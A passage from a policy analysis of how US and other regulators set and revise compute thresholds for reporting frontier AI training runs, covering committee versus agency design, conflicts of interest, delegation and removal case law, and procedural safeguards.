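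The record of state laws is consistent with the experts' concerns but does not prove them right. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine state bills, international codes and company proposals, finds that the strictest bills failed and that those that became law resemble what companies already do. For example, New York's RAISE Act originally required independent evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. But Illinois made independent evaluation compulsory, so the industry does not always get what it wants. Legislators may also have copied companies' practices because they were the only tested ones available. The record would look much the same whether companies had helped to write sensible rules or weakened them.

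The finding about agenda-setting is probably the most important one for a threshold. If companies and officials spend a year debating whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26, they may never ask whether the law should cover developers instead of models. A committee that could only change the number would make this more likely.

### Remedies and their costs

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest. Members publish a list of the shares they own, their past jobs and their consulting contracts, and outsiders can look for patterns in their votes, as researchers have done with the FDA's drug advisory committees. Disclosure does not remove a conflict, though, and a few good candidates will refuse to publish their finances.

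Recusal works much better for designating a company than for setting a general threshold. A member with shares in OpenAI can sit out a vote about OpenAI, but a vote on the threshold affects every large developer, so that member would have to miss the committee's most important decision. If a nine-member committee needs five votes to make a change and three members recuse themselves, five of the remaining six must agree. Two opponents can then block the change, when it would normally take five.

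The members who set the threshold should therefore sell their shares in AI developers before they start. Senior staff from those companies may lose a lot by selling early, and some will refuse the job. US tax law lets full-time officials who have to sell postpone the capital gains tax, but not part-time advisers. Congress could extend this to an AI committee at little cost. Banning members from joining a developer for a year or two afterwards would discourage them from favoring a company they hope to work for, but it would also deter younger experts from serving.

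Committee members are less likely to all share the industry's assumptions if they include academics, security specialists and consumer advocates, who would ask different questions. But if the members had less time than the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, they would depend on whoever wrote their briefings. If companies wrote the briefings, adding seats for other groups would change little.

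The best solution is for the committee to have its own technical staff, who could check developers' figures, run small experiments and explain the results to members who are not engineers. If 25 specialists cost $400,000 each a year, including overheads, the total would be $10 million a year, less than a tenth of the cost of training any model that SB 1047 would have covered.

Outside assessors can add expertise that the government cannot hire, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes using them in this way for the NSA's tests. But assessors paid by developers have a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's framework assumes that a private industry of assessors will develop where none exists now. Khan argues that a government-run service could be faster and more independent, since it would have only about five frontier developers to cover. The case for government staff is even stronger for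 checking pre-training reports, because the work is mostly arithmetic and the information is very sensitive.

### A committee or a specialist agency

Most of these remedies suit a permanent agency, which Erben and colleagues also prefer, better than a committee that meets a few times a year. An agency's staff can hold security clearances and compare this year's reports with last year's. They can also work full time for the public, which makes strict rules on shares and outside jobs more reasonable.

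An agency can act faster, too. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. If a developer used all of it at 40% of its peak speed, it would perform 6 × 10^20 operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^20) ≈ 167,000 seconds, or about 46 hours

Few developers would devote a whole data centre of that size to one run, but even a tenth of it would finish the run in less than three weeks. Part-time members could hardly arrange a meeting in that time, while an official on duty could read the notice and ask a question the same day.

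An agency's closeness to the industry is also its main weakness. Its officials would deal with the same five companies for years and need their cooperation. Khan warns that when a body can revise its standards freely, whichever company knows the technology best can keep influencing it. US law generally requires notice, public comment and published reasons for binding rules. These steps reduce the risk, though companies also write the best-informed comments. A committee with members from outside the industry could challenge assumptions that the agency's staff had stopped noticing.

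The best arrangement is probably an agency that receives the reports, keeps the data and proposes a threshold at least once a year. A small committee would examine each proposal before it takes effect. Its members would not need to know how to train a model, because they could question the agency's staff and see the confidential figures. Without a competent agency, the committee would get most of its facts from the companies the threshold is meant to cover.

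## How appointed deciders can be held to account

A well-staffed agency, with a committee to check its proposals, could still choose a threshold that most voters would reject. Voters could not remove the committee's members, and most would not know who they were. Critics of AI regulation and some people who want stricter rules both fear what such a body might do with its power.

### The democratic objection

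Requiring developers to send the government a form does little harm by itself. The danger is that a few appointees could extend the requirement to many more developers without a vote in any legislature. A committee that lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would double the number of models above it by the end of 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast.

Appointees could also turn the report into a request for permission. A developer that files a report and gets back a list of worried questions will hesitate to spend $100 million on training until the officials seem satisfied. Officials who can hurt the company in other ways do not need a formal power to refuse.

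Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, believes this has already happened with the release of finished models. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he calls the Trump administration's voluntary tests "a licensing system in disguise". The export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. The company said it had tested the model with officials beforehand and received assurances that it was safe. Londoño adds that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence, and that Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get them lifted.

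Londoño also opposes formal approval like the FDA's for drugs, but considers it less bad because the FDA has to give technical reasons that a company can dispute. AI models produce speech, so a government could use an approval power to punish companies whose models express views it dislikes. Adam Conner of the progressive Center for American Progress shares this fear and can easily imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's political content before allowing its release.

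The June episode is the critics' best evidence, but it concerned finished models, so it is weaker evidence about reporting duties. Neither of the two duties to report training runs has become a licensing requirement so far. Trump revoked the American duty after it had led to only one survey, and there is no public sign that the European Commission has delayed a training run.

### The reply

Legislatures often let appointed officials set technical criteria, including criteria for who must report. American nuclear companies have to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and Congress left the commission to define that phrase. Congress has delegated such decisions since its earliest years. In 1790 it let the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General grant patents for inventions they considered "sufficiently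 useful and important".

A legislature can also take back the power it delegated, but this can be difficult. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced the president's own power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress might then need two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators, to undo a delegation it had passed with far fewer votes.

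The most persuasive part of the reply is that somebody has to decide what the government hears about, and without a law that falls to company executives, who are also unelected. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. The signatories, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, argue that companies have not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary disclosure lets companies choose what to reveal.

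This is a good argument against leaving the choice to developers. It does not settle whether Congress or an appointed body should make the choice, because the signatories ask for "the government" to set the rules without specifying which part of it. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* offers another possibility. It dismisses pure self-regulation as somewhere between "naïveté and hubris", but would still have industry and civil society write the standards, backed by independent auditors and criminal penalties.

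Londoño and Conner disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but they want similar limits on officials. Both would have Congress define the officials' power, make them disclose their decisions, and give companies a way to challenge those decisions. So even many critics are mostly arguing about how strictly a statute should limit the officials.

### A broad definition, used sparingly

One advocacy group argued that the law should give appointed deciders broad discretion. Larsen (2023), in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, described a proposed federal authority that would license advanced AI systems and could shut down their development in an emergency. The law would define "frontier AI" broadly, and the authority would restrict only the few models that worried it. Larsen wanted the definition to cover "any model that could be catastrophically risky", and conceded that probably no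 model at the time was.

The case for a broad definition is sensible but incomplete. Nobody can predict a model's abilities exactly before training, so a narrow definition will miss some dangerous models, and officials will have no legal authority to act on them. If a broad definition covers a harmless model, officials can leave it alone. The Center planned a fast-track exemption for clearly safe models, and later considered a lower tier in which developers would have to report their models but would not need a licence.

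Readers of *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* on the forum LessWrong objected strongly. The tests for frontier AI included training on a trillion tokens and scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. One reader replied that the trillion-token test alone would cover nearly every language model of the previous six months, including many from small open-source projects. Another pointed out that 70% was about the level of GPT-3.5, which was nowhere near causing a catastrophe. Some expected an opaque bureaucracy that the large companies would capture.

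A third reader found a problem with any fixed threshold. If methods become twice as efficient every year, then after ten years a run of 10^24 operations can do what 10^27 does today, because 2^10 is about 1,000. A threshold low enough to stay safe for a decade will therefore cover a great many developers by the end. This reader suggested that the law instead lower the threshold steadily, for instance by half each year. A threshold that started at 10^26 would fall to about 3 × 10^24 after five years. Appointees would have no discretion to abuse, but the law would cover smaller and smaller developers even if nobody had found their models dangerous.

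The harm a broad definition does depends on what the law requires once a model is covered. Suppose the definition covers 100 models, of which officials want to restrict two. Under a licence with a two-week fast track, the other 98 developers wait a total of 196 weeks, and each has to trust that its approval will come. Under a reporting rule, they each fill in a form and continue without waiting. Larsen's argument is therefore fairly strong for reports but weak for licences, unless developers have unusual confidence in the regulator. A law that used the same broad definition for both would lose much of the benefit.

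### How much Congress can hand over

American courts put three main limits on a committee like this. The oldest comes from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to legislate. Congress can let others fill in the details only if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. In practice, the statute has to state a general policy and set boundaries clearly enough for a court to tell whether officials have stayed inside them. According to the Harvard Law Review comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

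The case behind that comment was about telephone subsidies. Phone companies pay into a fund that supports service for schools, libraries, rural areas and people on low incomes. Every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue and charges each company that share of its expected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the share was 25.2%, so a company expecting $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million. The challengers argued that appointed commissioners were levying a tax and that Congress had set no numerical limit on it.

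Six Supreme Court justices upheld the scheme in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the law lets the FCC collect only what is "sufficient" for the subsidies, neither too little nor too much. The law also identifies who can benefit, and restricts the subsidies to services that are essential, widely used and affordable. Congress could let the services change with technology within those conditions. Kagan thought a numerical limit would mean little by itself, since a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would set a limit but give no guidance.

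An AI statute could meet this standard fairly easily. Congress could tell a committee to set the threshold low enough to identify, before training, the models that might cause a defined kind of catastrophe, but no lower. The July FRONTIER Act contained a similar test. The 2023 executive order did not, though its description of a dangerous model would have given a court some guidance if Congress had enacted it.

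The more power Congress delegates, the more guidance it must give. The Yale Journal on Regulation identifies this as one of two principles that all three main opinions in the FCC case emphasise. Congress can give little guidance for a duty to file a form, but must give a lot for a licence that could affect the whole economy. If it wrote loose criteria for a reporting threshold and later attached a licence to it, developers could argue that the old criteria were no longer enough. That gives them some legal protection against the growth in power that critics fear. Three justices dissented in the FCC case and wanted tighter limits, so Congress would be prudent to write more guidance than the courts now require.

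The case also settles how far officials can rely on outsiders. A private company prepares the FCC's estimates, and the commission rarely changes them. The Court accepted this because the estimates have no effect until the commission approves them. In 1936, by contrast, the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers make rules for the rest of their industry. Outside assessors, or even AI developers, could therefore draft a threshold for an agency to adopt, but not impose it.

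### Who decides what the words mean

For 40 years, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. But if Congress has expressly told an agency to define a term, as it did with nuclear safety hazards, judges only check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

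*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor". In 2010 the department defined the term as motors of between a quarter and three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was not small. The court found the statute unclear and accepted the department's reading. Today a court would have to choose the better reading itself, and the manufacturers might win.

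The same thing could happen to an AI committee. Suppose a statute requires reports on "frontier models" and creates a committee to run the scheme, but does not say who defines the term. If the committee sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 could argue that "frontier" means the leading edge, and point out that Grok 4 used about 17 times as much computation as its planned run in 2025. The developer would have a reasonable chance of winning. Its case would be much weaker if Congress had added "as the committee defines by regulation" to the statute.

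However, that phrase could be too narrow or too broad. Permission to update a compute figure might not let the committee switch to another measure. If the permission is very broad, a sceptical court might apply the major questions doctrine and decide that Congress had never clearly approved the new measure. *Legal Considerations* gives the hypothetical example of an agency that uses compute for ten years and then adds a capability test to catch a new kind of model that needs little compute. Congress could reduce both risks by listing the measures it allows, such as compute, spending and the test results of a developer's earlier models.

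### Dismissing the members

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and in 1935 the Supreme Court had upheld that protection. Six justices overruled the 1935 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove at will officials who use the president's executive power.

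Roberts counted rule-making as executive power. One of his examples was the Federal Trade Commission's authority to decide what documents a company must hand over when it wants to buy another company. A committee that decided which developers must report a planned training run would be doing much the same thing, so the president could almost certainly remove its members at will, whatever term the statute gave them.

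The ruling leaves some room to protect officials from removal. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's particular history. It also did not rule out protection for bodies that only investigate and inform Congress, so members of a committee that advised Congress on the right threshold, but could not change it, might keep secure terms. The Court did not decide whether inferior officers, whom a department head appoints, can be protected. A committee along the lines that *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* suggests, with protected members and a secretary who can block their decisions, is therefore still possible but legally risky.

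If a court found the protection unlawful, it would probably strike out that clause and leave the committee in place, as the Supreme Court has done in earlier cases. The president would then control a committee that Congress had designed to be independent. Congress could guard against this by writing into the law that it takes back the power to change the threshold if a court strikes out the protection.

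Roberts defends presidential control as more democratic. He argues that when power is used badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning, which applies to any committee, that an executive of several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". But voters can blame a president only for decisions they know about. An NSA Director who applies a secret threshold answers fully to the president but hardly to the public. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority was upsetting more than a century of law and practice.

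The Congressional Research Service lists what Congress can still do. It can require Senate consent for appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote. The details matter a good deal. Take a committee with five seats, at most three of them for the president's party, that needs a four-fifths vote to change the threshold. The president dismisses the two opposition members. If the law counts members then serving, as the financial stability council's does, the remaining three can make the change:

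0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so three votes are enough

If the law requires four votes regardless of vacancies, three allies left on the committee can do nothing until the Senate confirms another member. The old threshold stays in force in the meantime, which is much safer than letting them raise it.

### The eight cases compared

The table covers the five attempts to decide which AI models or developers come under a rule, and the three review bodies in other fields.

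| Case | Who decides | Who can remove them | Who can overrule them | Are the criteria public? | Court review | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule, 2023–2025 | Commerce Secretary | President | President or Congress | The threshold was; there were none for changing it | Possible, but apparently no ruling | One survey, then revocation |
| California's SB 1047 | State agency, with a nine-member board's approval | Whoever appointed each member | Legislature | Yes | Never tested | Vetoed; a later law left changes to the Legislature |
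| EU AI Act | European Commission, with advice from 60 experts | European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission | Parliament or Council can veto a new threshold | Yes, but without weights | Yes | No known alert, designation or new threshold |
| US order of 2026 | NSA Director | President | President | No | The order creates no enforceable rights | Framework still unpublished |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Congress; an Under Secretary could raise thresholds | Commerce Secretary | Congress | Yes | Yes | Not law; since revised |
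| Financial stability council | Two-thirds of ten members, including the Treasury Secretary | President, for most members | A court or Congress | Yes, but without weights | Yes, for a designated company | Four designations, none still in force |
| Biology review committees | Funding agencies, after advice | Health department and its agencies | Funding agency or president | Yes, but open to interpretation | Rarely used | Few referrals; the newest body does not exist yet |
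| Medical panels | Task Force grades bind insurers; other panels advise | Health Secretary | Health Secretary or the agency advised | Mostly | Yes | Members replaced and meetings cancelled |

In all the American cases, at least some of the deciders could lose their posts for political reasons. The deciders also did less than their critics feared, and most of them stalled, lost their powers or never started. The Preventive Services Task Force is the clearest exception, because its members have added to insurers' legal duties for years without a vote in Congress. The biology rules also came to cover much more research, but the president's staff made those changes, not a committee. The record is too short to show that an AI committee would be equally timid, especially since three of the five AI schemes never took effect or have barely started.

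The cases differ most in what happens when nobody acts. The threshold in SB 1047 would have stayed in place, as the EU's does. When the financial council doesn't act, no company gets extra supervision, whereas research is still suspended because the biology committee is missing. These defaults have affected people at least as much as any vote.

Court review is one-sided in nearly every case that has it. A company that thinks it was wrongly included can usually sue, but people who think a company was wrongly left out usually cannot, as the release of Prudential showed. Officials who want to avoid lawsuits therefore have a reason to cover too few companies.

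### Testing the safeguards

Setting a floor and a ceiling in the statute would most directly address the fear of unlimited growth. For example, Congress could let a committee move the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and would then know in advance the most and the least the committee could do. A range would also protect the public by limiting exemptions. SB 1047 and the July FRONTIER Act protected only developers, because officials could freely exempt models but could add few or none.

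Any range goes out of date as technology advances. *Legal Considerations* describes how this happened to American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. The government defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed and had to keep raising the figure as ordinary computers caught up. Eventually the measure itself became useless, and for several years the controls did very little. Congress would have to review both the range and the measure it uses every two or three years.

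Publishing the reasons for decisions has the best record of any safeguard here. MetLife was able to win its case only because the financial council had to explain its decision and a judge could compare that explanation with the council's own guidance. The health department's review of dangerous pathogens was secret, so outsiders had nothing to examine. Officials should also publish their reasons when they decline to lower a threshold, because the people who would object have little access to the courts.

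Notice and comment gives everyone a chance to object before a rule takes effect, but it may take too long. The Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule in 2024. White House review can add several months, and a final rule usually takes effect only after another 30 to 60 days. Khan cites a slower case, in which Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022 and the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report four years later. An AI law should therefore contain a reporting threshold that applies from the first day.

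Congress can also shorten the procedure. It could require 30 days of comments and a decision within 90 days. In an emergency, it could let officials lower the threshold immediately, but the change would expire after six months unless they confirmed it through the normal process. Agencies can already skip some steps for good cause. The Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait in October 2023, when it tightened controls on selling AI chips to China.

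The European legislative veto would not work in the United States. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an official's decision by a vote of one house. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. A president who supports a restriction on AI models could therefore veto the kind of congressional override that Conner suggests. A waiting period before a new threshold takes effect would at least give Congress time to object publicly or attach conditions to the agency's budget.

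An expiry date is a stronger check. If the committee's power to change the threshold lapses after five years, a president who wants to keep it has to persuade Congress to renew it. Without an expiry date, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to end the power over the president's veto. Deadlock in Congress could end a useful law, but Congress can avoid that by letting only the power to make changes expire, while the reporting duty and the last threshold continue. The EU's version is weaker because the Commission's five-year power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

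The more a decision burdens a developer, the faster the appeal needs to be. An ordinary appeal is good enough for a duty to report. MetLife waited 15 months from its designation to its court victory, which would be far too long for a developer whose training run officials had stopped. That developer would need a hearing within days, as the July FRONTIER Act would have allowed.

Deadlines for officials are harder to get right. Under the framework OpenAI proposed in June, the government would have to test each frontier model before release, but a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Khan points out that the strength of the requirement would then depend on how well the testers were staffed. That is a serious weakness in a licensing system, but letting developers go ahead after a missed deadline is the right rule for reporting, because they should not have to wait for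 an official to finish reading their report.

Congress would still have to stop officials from using other laws, such as export controls, to turn the report into a licence. LawAI argues that, even if the danger from Anthropic's models was real, the government should not have had to improvise with powers that were not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Conner would apply disclosure and court review to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". Congress could include the same rule in a reporting law. A developer could start training once it filed its report, and an official who wanted to stop the run would have to use one published procedure, give reasons and defend them in court.
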